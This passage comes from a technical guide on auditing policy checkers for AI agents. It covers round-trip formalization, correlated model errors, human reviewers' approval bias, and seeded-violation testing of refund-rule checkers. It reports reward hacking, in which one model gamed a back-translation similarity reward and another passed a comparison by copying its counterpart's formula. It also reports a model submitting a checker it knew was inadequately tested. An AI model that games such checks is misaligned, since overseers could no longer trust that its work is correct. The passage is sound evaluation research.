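One of the paper's authors, who has formal-methods training, compared 25 of Claude's original formulas with the rules without knowing the solver's results. The author judged that one of the 14 formulas that had passed the round trip and three of the 11 that had failed were not fully faithful. Each of these four had only a minor fault, such as a wrong bound or a missing qualifier.

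The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. If the four faulty formulas were distributed at random among the 25, at least three would be in the failing group about 21% of the time. The other eight formulas in that group were faithful, so most of the disagreements were false alarms about the original formula. This fits Claude's own diagnoses, in which it usually attributed the disagreement to a later translation.

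A larger but rougher check compared each rule with its English description using an older language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for 24.1% of disagreeing rules and 15.1% of agreeing ones, before any repair and across both models and both bodies of law. The older model is known to rely too much on shared words, and it had no special training on legal text. Some connection between disagreement and a mismatched description is still plausible, even though the solver never reads the rule, because complicated wording is likely to cause mistakes in all three translations.

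### Using different models

An auditor can use a model from another company for the last translation, since it may be less likely to fill a gap in the English the same way. This helps only if the English has such a gap. Every competent model should translate "on any order" into the same condition.

It may be more useful to have the second model formalize the policy itself. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026), one model wrote formal criteria for admitting patients to a clinical trial, and another wrote a program that had to match them. When both started from the same list of extracted facts, they agreed on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. When each read the original text, two copies of GPT-4.1-mini agreed on 54 of 91. Some of that disagreement was built into the test, because one copy was told to read literally and the other to infer the intended meaning. But a round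 trip resembles the version with shared facts, since the last model sees only what the original formula contained.

Independent formalizations can also contain the same mistake. In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) had separate models formalize the requirements for ten programming tasks without seeing each other's work. The system wrongly approved three of 33 violations, all in one task where the models that wrote the two formalizations and the three that wrote the code had all resolved an ambiguity the same way.

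Such coincidences happen more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in code, where a few kinds of bug recurred across models and programming languages.

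Agreement between models brought a modest improvement in a test of the Amazon service, which checks chatbot answers against a formalized policy. Requiring three translations of each answer to agree, instead of relying on one, cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 in 1,689 decisions. Correct approvals also fell, from 317 to 169, so the share of approvals that were wrong only fell from 7.8% to 5.6%. A model wrote the formalized policies in this test, and no human corrected them. Some of the remaining errors may come from mistakes in those policies, which agreement about the answers can't remove.

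### Repair that aims at agreement

A system that keeps making repairs until two formulas agree may reach agreement by dropping a difficult exception, because a formula with fewer conditions is easier to translate into English and back without losing any. Restarting until the solver finds agreement carries the same risk as rerunning a judge until it approves.

Shebzukhov (2026), in *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, saw a model exploit this kind of target. Shebzukhov trained a small model to formalize mathematics and rewarded it when a back-translation resembled the original text. The average similarity score rose from 0.51 to 0.67, but some of the model's output looked so much like English that the back-translator repeated the original statement, which earned the full reward whether or not the formalization was right. Maji also saw a weak model take a shortcut,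 passing the comparison by calling the other model's formula instead of writing its own.

The driving-law experiment by Saha and colleagues shows that formulas can agree with each other without being faithful to the law, even when no such trick is involved. The competing formulas converged for 107 of 108 laws, but the human judges rejected about one in six of the sample violations.

The Texas study shows no clear sign that repair did this kind of damage. The rougher check found a mismatch in 39 of 258 agreeing rules before repair and in 57 of 378 after repair in which each model diagnosed its own failures. Both rates are 15.1%, so the newly agreeing rules don't seem to have been worse than the others. However, some repairs changed the English that this check uses, so it can't show whether the formulas themselves stayed faithful.

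An auditor can reduce the risk by keeping the original formula and the result of the first round trip. If a repair changes the original formula, the solver can look for a case where the old and new versions give different verdicts. The auditor should accept the change only if the policy supports the new verdict on that case.

### Deciding which rules to review first

A round trip is most useful for deciding the order in which people review the rules. Without repair, it takes only three model calls and one solver query per rule, apart from the work of building the vocabulary. When the formulas differ, the solver also gives the reviewer a case to start from. The reviewer can ask how the policy applies to a check on order 16 and a refund on order 17, and will then know which formula is wrong.

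The Texas figures suggest that a reviewer who started with the disagreements would find problems somewhat faster than one who took the rules in random order. Before repair, 195 of the 453 round trips (43%) ended in disagreement, and these contained 47 of the 86 mismatches (55%) that the rougher check found. On requirements like those for the dialysis machine, where every round trip ended in agreement, the results would not help the reviewer decide where to start.

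Rules that agree still need review, because 39 of the 86 mismatches were among them. It makes sense to start with those that contain exceptions, compound conditions or thresholds that depend on something else, and with any where a mistake would have serious consequences. The reviewer should compare the English description with the policy, since the solver has not done so.

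## What people notice when they review formulas and English renderings

A reviewer who compares a checker's English description with the policy can stop a faulty checker only by noticing where the two differ. In experiments, people who read formulas and translations often missed such differences, and some obvious remedies didn't help.

### Judging formulas in a game

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge formulas in signal temporal logic. Each formula restricted how a team could move in a simple version of capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win the game, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy the formula. Each person judged 30 cases and earned a small bonus for every right answer.

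Participants were right in 45% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the formulas guaranteed a win, so someone who approved every formula without reading it could expect to score 50%.

The participants were biased towards approving. They were right significantly more often than wrong when a formula guaranteed a win, but wrong significantly more often than right when it permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues report these differences as effect sizes (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations), not percentages. They suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan, although finding one doesn't show that the other plans win.

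A formula that permits a loss resembles an overly loose policy checker. The first draft of the refund checker accepts an eligibility check on any order, so it is the kind of checker a biased reviewer would approve. It gives the right verdict on an ordinary refund, so someone who tries it on one may not look further.

Participants saw the formulas in three formats: the raw formula, a decision tree, and English text that replaced the symbols with words and indented the nested conditions. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The English was a literal rendering, much like a template's output, so the result suggests that people may not understand what a rule permits just because they can read it in words. The study could have missed a small benefit, though.

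People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 participants with the most experience were very confident even when they were wrong. An engineer's confidence in a checker is therefore weak evidence that it is faithful.

### Asking reviewers to construct examples

The same research group then tested whether people do better when they have to work through examples. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) gave 55 people ten formulas each. One group only judged whether each formula guaranteed a win. Two other groups had to draw three winning trajectories before approving a formula, or one losing trajectory before rejecting it. For one of these two groups, software also checked that each trajectory satisfied the formula.

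| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew trajectories | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew trajectories, with software checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but drawing trajectories took almost twice as long. Overall accuracy was 65%, which can't be compared directly with the earlier 45% because there were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would have scored 50%. Participants did about equally well on formulas that guaranteed a win and on those that didn't, so the approval bias did not recur. An auditor should plan for the bias but not assume that every reviewer has it.

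The trajectories people drew suggest why drawing them helped so little. In the group without software checks, 34% of the trajectories broke the formula they were supposed to satisfy. When a formula permitted a loss, people who wrongly approved it were more likely than those who rightly rejected it to have drawn trajectories that satisfied it. Presumably those who approved it found three winning runs and took these as grounds for approval.

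One participant took a more useful approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. A reviewer of the refund checker could similarly imagine an agent trying to pay out money without asking the customer, and look for a way it could do this and still pass the checker.

### What readers of back-translations catch

Policy owners who can't read code have a similar problem to people who use machine translation to write in a language they can't read. Many of these users check the translation by translating it back into their own language.

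Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, had 52 English speakers write requests for web forms in Czech or Estonian with the help of machine translation. Seeing a back-translation raised their confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but native speakers who rated the translations found no significant improvement in quality. The participants could rephrase their requests, so the study measured the texts they produced rather than how many errors they noticed. Still, it gives another reason not to treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence that a rendering is correct.

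Back-translation helped more in a study of serious errors. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, showed 65 physicians 28 sentences from hospital discharge instructions, with Chinese translations that they couldn't read. The physicians decided whether to give each translation to a patient. One group saw a back-translation, and the other saw an automatic rating of the translation's quality. One sentence told the patient which antibiotics to take, and its translation contained a dangerous error. Of the physicians who saw the back-translation, 94% withheld it, compared with 53% of those who saw the rating.

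Back-translation did not improve the physicians' decisions overall, measured by a score that combines accuracy with confidence. The group that saw back-translations did better on inadequate translations and worse on adequate ones than the group that saw ratings. That group may therefore have done well on dangerous errors partly because it was more willing to reject translations. This tendency might be useful when reviewing a policy checker, since a false alarm only means looking at one rule again.

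Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared back-translation with three other aids. They asked 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 information were safe to share. Each person judged 20 translations, half good and half bad, first without help and then with one of the aids. The table shows how often the participants were right.

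| Aid | All, before | All, with aid | Good translations, with aid | Bad translations, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights on suspected errors | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| A model's explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Questions and answers | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Even with a back-translation, people approved 38% of the bad translations. An auditor who relied on one such reader could miss many of the faulty checkers.

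The question-and-answer aid used a model to write questions about the original text. It then answered each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation, and coloured the answers to show whether they matched. This group did best, but it had also done best without help, and its gain of 10.6 points was about the same as the 11.3 points from back-translation alone. The format is still attractive for policies because a reader has to consider each detail. For the original refund rule and the first draft of its checker, the table would look like this:

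| Question | Answer from the policy | Answer from the description |
|---|---|---|
| Which order must the agent check? | The one it is about to refund | Any order |
| What must the check return? | Eligible | Any result |
| Who must confirm? | The customer | The customer |

Explanations from a model caused people to change a right answer to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for back-translations. So if a model judge has also compared the checker with the policy, the reviewer should give a verdict before seeing the judge's.

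### Fluent descriptions and missing errors

Policy reviewers may find errors harder to spot than these readers did. A bad machine translation often comes back as odd English, which alerts the reader, but language models write fluent descriptions of both faulty and correct checkers. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), a pilot study with 89 participants, compared reactions to good, clumsy and misleading translations. According to Oksanen's summary in *INVAR-Agri* (2026), people trusted fluent but wrong translations more than clumsy ones.

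The content of a policy is also harder to compare. A wrong drug or a missing word can be visible in one sentence, but the effect of a rule may depend on the order of several events. A reviewer needs to notice differences between two English texts and also work out everything a rule permits. The translation studies show that people can notice some differences, but the capture-the-flag studies show that they struggle to work out everything a rule permits.

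Reviewers cannot catch an error that the description has removed. Oksanen tested this risk with operator manuals for farm machinery in 24 languages. He or she planted errors in the translations, such as weakening "must" to "should", and used a small language model to translate the altered translations back into English. Before any special training, the model kept the weakened wording in 94% of cases. After training on the same manufacturer's manuals, it kept the weakened wording in only 30%, and in most of the other cases it restored the expected "must".

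The model's score on a standard measure of translation quality rose from 80.0 to 84.9. Oksanen also compared a sample of the back-translations by hand without knowing which version of the model had produced each one. All nine of the untrained model's sentences showed the weakened obligation, and none of the trained model's nine did.

Similarly, if a company trains its describer on its own policies to make the descriptions sound familiar, the describer could learn what the company's rules usually require and describe those requirements regardless of what the checker enforces. A general model is safer, and the auditor should test it on checkers with known faults before trusting its descriptions.

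### Aids that change the reviewer's task

Reviewers may do better checking a formula one part at a time than judging it as a whole. *nl2spec* links each phrase of a requirement to a part of the formula, and the user can correct one link at a time. In one example, the system translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" into a formula that required both to hold at all times. Changing the link for "b holds as well" to "→ b" corrected the whole formula.

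The developers started with 36 difficult sentences from five experts, and 16 of the first translations were right. They corrected 15 of the other 20 by editing the links, usually in one or two rounds. This shows that the links are a good way to make corrections, but the developers already knew the intended meanings. The experts in this "user study" only wrote the sentences and did not look for errors, so the study doesn't show whether the links help people notice errors.

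The first draft of the refund checker shows why they might not:

| Words in the policy | Part of the draft formula |
|---|---|
| "a refund of more than $200" | `Refund(o, a) ∧ a > 200` |
| "check that the order is eligible" | `O ∃p ∃v Check(p, v)` |
| "get the customer's confirmation" | `O Yes` |

The table looks complete because every phrase has a match. A reader would quickly see if the confirmation were missing, but to find the draft's real errors, they still have to notice that `p` can be any order and `v` any result.

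Req2LTL, a system that translates requirements into temporal logic, shows the structure of a formula as a diagram. In one test, 13 of 112 formulas were wrong, and users corrected them within 10 minutes. This suggests that the diagram may help people repair formulas, but these figures alone don't show how many errors they would have found without it. Siu and colleagues tested a different kind of diagram, decision trees, and found that it did not make people significantly more accurate.

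The evidence for showing reviewers concrete cases is somewhat better. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier experiment by Greenman and colleagues, in which students and researchers judged whether a single trajectory satisfied a formula. These participants were right more often than those who had to consider every possible trajectory, but the comparison is loose because they had some training in temporal logic and only two answers to choose from. They had more trouble with trajectories that broke the formula.

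An auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by running the checker, which returns a verdict on any trajectory without human interpretation. The reviewer then only has to decide what the policy requires for that trajectory, as in the questions with distinguishing trajectories.

People also make mistakes when they judge concrete cases. In *Policy by Example* (2017), eight participants labelled examples to specify security policies, then reviewed their own labels by hand. An interactive system then helped each participant find at least as many further errors as they had found by hand. If a reviewer's verdict conflicts with the checker's, the auditor should therefore ask the reviewer again before changing the checker.

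Several other ideas remain untested on reviewers in these studies. Siu and colleagues propose showing reviewers several specifications and asking which one is right, so that approval is no longer the easy answer. For the refund rule, a reviewer could choose between "a check on that order" and "a check on any order" without knowing which one describes the checker. Hurley and colleagues suggest using software to find trajectories that only just satisfy a formula, since these are likely to reveal unintended permissions. A timeline of each trajectory would also make the order of events easier to follow, but these studies did not measure how much it would help.

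### A review procedure

These results suggest a procedure for human review, though none of the studies above tested it as a whole. The first reviewer should be a colleague of the policy's owner who hasn't seen the policy. This reviewer gets a literal description of the checker and a few trajectories, and predicts the checker's verdict on each.

Take the owner's revised refund rule. It requires the customer to confirm any refund that brings the total refunded on an order above $200. Suppose the description of the new checker is:

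> If a refund brings the total refunded on an order above 200, an earlier check of that order must have returned "eligible", and the customer must have said yes earlier to a refund of that amount on that order.

In one trajectory, the agent finds that order 17 is eligible, the customer agrees to one $150 refund on it, and the agent issues two. The correct prediction is "satisfied", because under this description one "yes" covers both refunds. If the colleague predicts "violated", they have probably added a sensible condition that the description doesn't contain. The auditor then runs the checker. If its verdict differs from a careful prediction, the description is wrong or incomplete, and the describer needs to rewrite it.

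Next, the owner reads the policy and decides what the verdict should be, without seeing the prediction or the checker's result. Here the owner should answer "violated", because the customer never confirmed the second refund. The disagreement reveals the fault even if the owner would have approved the description. Hurley and colleagues' results suggest that the auditor should supply the trajectories, because reviewers who must invent their own tend to choose cases that work. The owner should judge the cases before comparing the description with the policy clause by clause, using a question-and-answer table.

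The auditor should also mix in descriptions of checkers with known faults, along with descriptions of checkers known to be correct, which would expose a reviewer who rejects everything. Reviewers should know that the set contains planted faults but not how many. A handful of planted faults is too few to measure a reviewer's ability. Someone who notices 62% of faults, about the rate for bad translations in Ki and colleagues' back-translation group, would find all of three planted faults 24% of the time and all of ten less than 1% of the time.

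| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Hide the policy at first reading | Inference. Hiding it helped model describers, but these studies did not test it on human readers |
| Predict verdicts on supplied trajectories | Inference, with some support from the better results on single trajectories |
| Answer questions about each detail | Tested on readers of translations, but not on policy reviewers |
| Mix in known faults | Inference. Experiments found approval bias, but did not test this remedy |
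| Record a reason for each approval | Inference. Making people justify their answers with examples did not significantly improve accuracy |

Recorded reasons are useful mainly because they let someone else check an approval later. A note such as "Looks right" doesn't help with that. In a useful record, the reviewer names the trajectory that seemed most likely to expose a fault, gives the verdict the policy calls for, and quotes the policy wording that settles it. For the revised refund rule, the reviewer might write: "Two $150 refunds on order 17 with one confirmation. The checker correctly returns 'violated', because the policy requires the customer to confirm 'that refund'." The reviewer can write this only after someone has repaired the checker.

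## Testing the checker on trajectories with known violations

An auditor can label a set of trajectories with the correct verdicts and run every new version of the checker on it. Some trajectories contain a *seeded violation*, a breach of the rule that the auditor added to test whether the checker is too loose. Others are *valid variants*, which obey the rule in a different way from the reference example and test whether the checker is too strict.

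### Seeding one violation

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a trajectory that obeys the rule.
2. Make one edit that breaks the rule.
3. Run the tool calls again from the start, so that later results fit the edit.
4. Have someone decide the right verdict from the policy, without seeing the checker's.
5. Run the checker on both the original and the edited trajectory.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) automated much of this for a simulated support desk that handles refunds. The written procedure tells the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm eligibility. The agent must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or escalate the case if the order isn't eligible. A fixed script produces correct runs. A second program edits one step in the script's list of tool calls and replays the list in a fresh copy of the environment. If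 the edit inserts an invented product code, the lookup fails, just as it would for a real agent.

Replay is also safer for testing the refund rule. To create a trajectory in which the eligibility check fails, an auditor can change the purchase date in the test database and run all the calls again. If the auditor only replaced the tool's answer with "not eligible", an earlier lookup might still show that the customer bought the item last week, well inside the return period.

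The test environment also has to let the agent break the rule. Mohammadi's refund tool issues the refund even if the agent never checked eligibility. If the tool returned an error instead, the trajectory would contain no violation.

Breaking only one rule takes some care. In Mohammadi's environment, deleting the eligibility check also removes the only source of the authorised amount. A later refund of that amount would break another rule, which forbids numbers that don't come from the request or an earlier tool result. The program therefore changes the refund to the full price, which the order lookup shows. Similarly, an auditor who replaces the check on order 17 with a check on order 16 should make sure that order 16 is eligible. Otherwise, a checker that reads the result but ignores the order number will flag the trajectory because order 16 is ineligible, and will appear to have detected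 that the wrong order was checked.

Rerunning the tools doesn't update what the agent wrote. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunded the full price but its reply still gave the lower, authorised amount. This mismatch gives an evaluator a second clue, which real runs would probably lack. When a language model controlled the agent, it stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. An auditor who deletes an eligibility check should therefore also delete a message such as "I've checked, and your order is eligible."

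The correct verdict for an edited trajectory needs confirming because the edit might not break the rule. For example, if the agent checked order 17 twice, deleting one check leaves the trajectory compliant.

### Ten trajectories for the refund rule

The table shows tests of the refund checker's first draft against the original rule, which requires an eligibility check and the customer's confirmation before a refund over $200. Case 1 is the reference example, and the other cases differ from it only as described.

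| | Trajectory | Right verdict | Draft's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent checks order 17, the tool returns "eligible", the customer agrees, and the agent refunds $250 on order 17 | satisfied | satisfied |
| 2 | The customer agrees before the agent checks the order | satisfied | satisfied |
| 3 | The agent checks order 17 and then order 16, and both are eligible | satisfied | satisfied |
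| 4 | The agent skips the check | violated | violated |
| 5 | The agent checks only order 16, which is eligible | violated | **satisfied** |
| 6 | The tool returns "not eligible" for order 17 | violated | **satisfied** |
| 7 | The customer agrees only after the refund | violated | violated |
| 8 | The agent skips the check and refunds $200.01 | violated | violated |
| 9 | The agent skips the check and refunds exactly $200 | not applicable | not applicable |
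| 10 | The agent issues no refund | not applicable | not applicable |

Cases 2 and 3 would expose a stricter checker, such as one that requires the check to come before the confirmation or one that looks only at the most recent check. Cases 8 and 9 lie on either side of the limit. A checker that uses "at least 200" gets case 9 wrong, and so does one that reads amounts in cents as dollars. The agent skips the eligibility check in both cases so that a wrong limit changes the verdict from "not applicable" to "violated". If the agent had done everything properly, the same mistake would produce "satisfied", which nobody is likely to investigate. Case 10 would expose a checker that inflates the compliance rate by reporting "satisfied" when there was no refund to judge.

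The set has no cases for the two questions that only the policy's owner could answer. Once the owner answers them, the auditor should add cases that depend on the answers, such as two $150 refunds on one order with a single confirmation. The auditor should also include any trajectory that exposed a fault earlier in the audit.

### Calculating sensitivity and specificity

*Sensitivity* is the share of violating trajectories that the checker flags, and *specificity* is the share of compliant trajectories that it passes. A trajectory to which the rule doesn't apply counts as compliant here, since it contains no violation.

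```
sensitivity = flagged violations / all violations      = 3 / 5 = 60%
specificity = passed compliant   / all compliant       = 5 / 5 = 100%
```

These two figures treat "satisfied" and "not applicable" as the same result, so the auditor should also compare the exact verdicts.

The 60% sensitivity depends on which violations the auditor chose. In the earlier example of 100 large refunds, the same draft flagged only eight of the 20 violations, a sensitivity of 40%. If the auditor added ten more trajectories with a skipped check to the table, sensitivity would rise from 60% to 87% without any change to the checker. Reporting each kind of violation separately is more informative because it shows that the draft catches every skipped check but misses every check made on the wrong order.

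A perfect score also proves less than it seems to. Suppose a repaired checker flags all 30 violations in a larger test. If it misses a share *p* of violations in general, the chance of seeing no misses in 30 independent cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance is 21% when *p* is 5%, and still 4% when *p* is 10%. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which the chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^30 = 0.05
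p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095
```

A checker that misses nothing in 30 cases could still have a miss rate of almost 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 cases without a miss. Mohammadi uses a slightly more cautious version, in which the chance of seeing no misses must fall to 2.5% instead of 5%, so its limit for 30 cases is 11.6%.

The same reasoning applies to false alarms. One of Mohammadi's evaluators flagged none of 100 compliant runs, so the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 3.6%. If 50 of 1,000 real runs contained a fault, the evaluator would catch about 43 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, it would also flag about 34 of the 950 compliant runs, so only about 55% of its alarms would be genuine.

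The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the violations that will occur when the checker is in use. Thirty copies of case 4 with different names and order numbers count as one test, because the code treats them alike.

### What the evaluators in trajectory-judge missed

Mohammadi tested five evaluators on 100 compliant runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six edits. The table shows three of the evaluators. The first, a handwritten program with eight rules, is the closest to a policy checker. The other two use the same small language model, Qwen2.5 14B. One gets only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, while the other gets every step and instructions to check each one against the procedure.

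| Edit | Flagged by the eight rules | Flagged from the reply only | Flagged from every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the item's refund policy | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product code | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without an eligibility check | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Ignores the authorised amount and refunds more | 100% | 76% | 100% |
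| Stops before refunding or escalating | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 50% | 18% |
| None (compliant run) | 0% | 33% | 0% |

The eight rules catch every fault of four kinds but miss the other two kinds completely, because no rule requires the agent to read the item's policy or checks the wording of the reply. Testing only the first four kinds would not have revealed these gaps.

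Mohammadi then wrote a ninth rule that requires the exact sequence of calls in the script. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent never read the policy and flagged none of the 100 compliant runs. But when a language model controlled the agent in 60 new conversations, the ninth rule flagged 27 of the 47 that the original eight rules had passed. Most of the 27 had escalated more than once, and two had looked up the customer twice. The 100 compliant runs couldn't reveal this problem because they all came from the same script, so they weren't a real test of specificity.

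The evaluator that saw only the reply couldn't detect any of the first four kinds of fault, because those edits left the reply unchanged. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the compliant runs they came from equally often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the original runs from the flag rate on their edited versions, which gives zero for all four kinds.

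This subtraction is useful for policy checkers too. If a checker returns "violated" for both an edited trajectory and its compliant original, it hasn't detected the edit. The smallest model in the study, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, with 99% sensitivity and zero specificity.

The evaluator that checked every step missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. Mohammadi had written only four distinct promises. The evaluator caught one of them, a promised voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. The 50 runs are therefore closer to four independent cases than to fifty. A newer model would probably do better, but the same caution about repeated wording would apply.

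### Valid solutions that checkers reject

The draft refund checker errs by passing violations. In the largest test of model-written checkers, *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), rejecting correct solutions was the more common error. *VerifierBench* gave models the instructions and environment for a task, asked them to write a program that decides whether any proposed solution is correct, and then ran each program on cases the model had not seen.

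The benchmark has 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. In 95 tasks the checker examines tool calls, in 80 it examines the agent's actions or the resulting state of an application, and in 47 it examines changes to software. Of the 4,993 hidden cases, 1,566 are valid solutions: one reference solution for each task and 1,344 valid variants, some with only cosmetic changes and others that solve the task differently. The 3,427 invalid cases consist of 2,629 ordinary errors and 798 attacks designed to fool a checker.

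Yin and colleagues call a valid solution a "positive" case. Their true positive rate is therefore what this reference calls specificity, and their true negative rate is sensitivity. Across 19 models, specificity ranged from 21.1% to 70.2% and sensitivity from 79.2% to 96.3%. Every model did worse on valid solutions than on invalid ones. Here are six of the 19:

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum minus 100 |
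|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 94.6% | 67.4% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.3% | 67.7% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.2% | 70.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 96.3% | 56.5% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.2% | 65.5% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 89.5% | 21.1% | 10.6 |

The last column shows the benchmark's main score. A program that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. All 19 models ran in the same agent software. The best result overall, 66.2, came from Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's tool, Claude Code, with a sensitivity of 90.4% and a specificity of 75.8%.

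Specificity averaged 79.2% for tool calls, 40.2% for software changes and 27.7% for tasks that depend on actions or application state. The last group includes customer-service tasks from tau2-bench, the benchmark that supplied the airline rules. These programs had to judge a whole task, whereas a policy checker judges only one rule and so has fewer ways to make a mistake. The figures are a reason to test policy checkers on valid variants, but they don't predict how often those checkers will fail.

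Most of the wrongly rejected solutions came from programs that rejected every case for their task. In the detailed records for nine of the models, such programs accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of the false rejections. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6-astra, between 68 and 75 of its 222 programs rejected everything. Any such program would have scored 100% on a test made up only of violations.

An auditor needs only one compliant trajectory to expose a checker that rejects everything. The remaining false rejections are harder to find because they come from checkers that accept the reference solution but reject some of its variants.

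### Self-tests that repeat the mistake

The models in VerifierBench could test their programs before submitting them, but they still missed faults. To see why, Yin and colleagues read 16 faulty programs by GPT-6-astra and the records of how it had written them. Each program contained a condition that the task didn't require, and together these conditions caused 119 false rejections.

In eight of the 16, the model had tested only solutions that its mistaken condition already allowed. One program, for a repair to the web framework Django, rejected any change to certain files, although the task permitted such changes. The model tried a valid repair in a different file, `query.py`, and revised its program until that repair passed. None of its tests changed any of the files that the program protected, and more tests on `query.py` would not have revealed the problem.

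Testing more invalid solutions wouldn't have helped either. A bad repair to a protected file correctly gets the verdict "fail", but the program may have rejected it only because of the file's location. Similarly, a checker for the refund rule that requires the eligibility check to come before the confirmation gives the right verdict in cases 1 and 4 to 8. Only case 2, in which the customer agrees first, shows that the checker is too strict.

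For the other eight programs, no complete valid solution passed in the model's own tests. One of these programs checked a task in which a bank customer wanted a new credit card. The model left a harmless tool that looks up past disputes off its list of permitted tools. The program therefore treated any use of that tool as an unauthorized change and rejected all nine valid solutions. The model's own test of a valid solution failed because the model had already used its 20 permitted runs of the environment. The model wrote in its final message that the test was incomplete, but submitted the program anyway.

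Raising GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort from low to high barely changed its score, which rose by 0.5 points in one agent program and fell by 1.3 in another. It used up its runs much more often at high effort. With the first program, this happened in 77 of 127 tasks, compared with 4 at low effort. Developers who let a model test its own checker should set aside some runs for the final version, and treat a test that couldn't finish as no evidence either way.

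An auditor shouldn't count a checker's own tests as part of the audit, because the model that wrote the checker also chose the tests, and one misreading of the policy can affect both. It is better to derive valid variants from the policy itself. For each condition in the checker, the auditor can ask what the policy leaves open and build a trajectory that uses that freedom.

### Checking the test cases

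Test cases can be wrong too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks, each with its original benchmark's grading program, and dropped 45 because the program or its answer key was faulty. They dropped all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of which had a grading program that counted skipped tests as passed.

They applied six checks to the cases and the original grading programs. The same checks are useful for a small set of refund trajectories:

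| Check | What Yin and colleagues did | How it applies to the refund cases |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Ran the original grading program on every case and compared its verdict with the label | Run an existing trusted checker, if there is one, and settle every disagreement from the policy |
| Repeatability | Ran each case again from the same starting state | Important if `customer_says_yes` calls a language model, whose answer may vary |
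| Provenance | Linked each verdict to the exact case and program version | Store the checker's version with every result |
| Consistent labels | Looked for cases with identical input and opposite labels | Cases 1 and 6 would clash if the trajectory left out tool results |
| Trivial programs | Confirmed that the cases expose programs that accept everything, reject everything or accept only the reference solution | Cases 4 to 8, 1 to 3, and 2 and 3 do this |
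| Mutation testing | Changed one condition in the grading program and confirmed that some verdict changed | An auditor can do the same with mutants of the checker |

All 222 remaining tasks passed all six checks. Yin and colleagues point out that agreement between a label and a grading program doesn't prove that either is correct, so someone still has to confirm each label against the policy.

### Checkers that compare a run with itself

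*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers for long tasks that span several desktop applications. The researchers took a correct run, changed one intermediate value and let the later steps continue from it. An edit might move a date by a week, leave out a fee or swap two names. They counted the edit as caught if a later check failed, or if the final outputs or stored data differed from those of the correct run.

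The researchers made 17,857 such runs, and 5,929 of them (33%) went undetected. For the typical task, the tests caught 64% of the edits. The researchers kept only tasks whose tests caught at least half of the edits, which left 327 of 417. The 33% isn't quite a miss rate, because the final outputs and data in the undetected runs matched the correct ones, so some of the edits probably made no difference to the task.

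Of the 135 original checkers that a model had written for the source tasks, 76 used only values from the run they were checking, so they could test whether the run was consistent but not whether it was correct. Hu and colleagues therefore replaced many of these values with the known correct ones and added the comparison with the correct run's results. Without these two changes, the median catch rate falls from 64% to zero, and only 3 of the 417 tasks remain.

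A refund checker would have the same weakness if it tested whether the agent refunded the amount it had quoted to the customer. An agent that misread the order and then acted on its mistake would pass. A policy checker usually has no correct run to compare with, so it should take facts from tool results instead of the agent's own statements.

### Easy edits and hard ones

A checker can catch every seeded violation only because the violations are obvious. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild scientific programs and wrote a checker to compare each rebuilt program's output with the original's. The checker rejected conspicuous changes in a first test, but the researchers decided that such tests could overstate its reliability and made harder ones.

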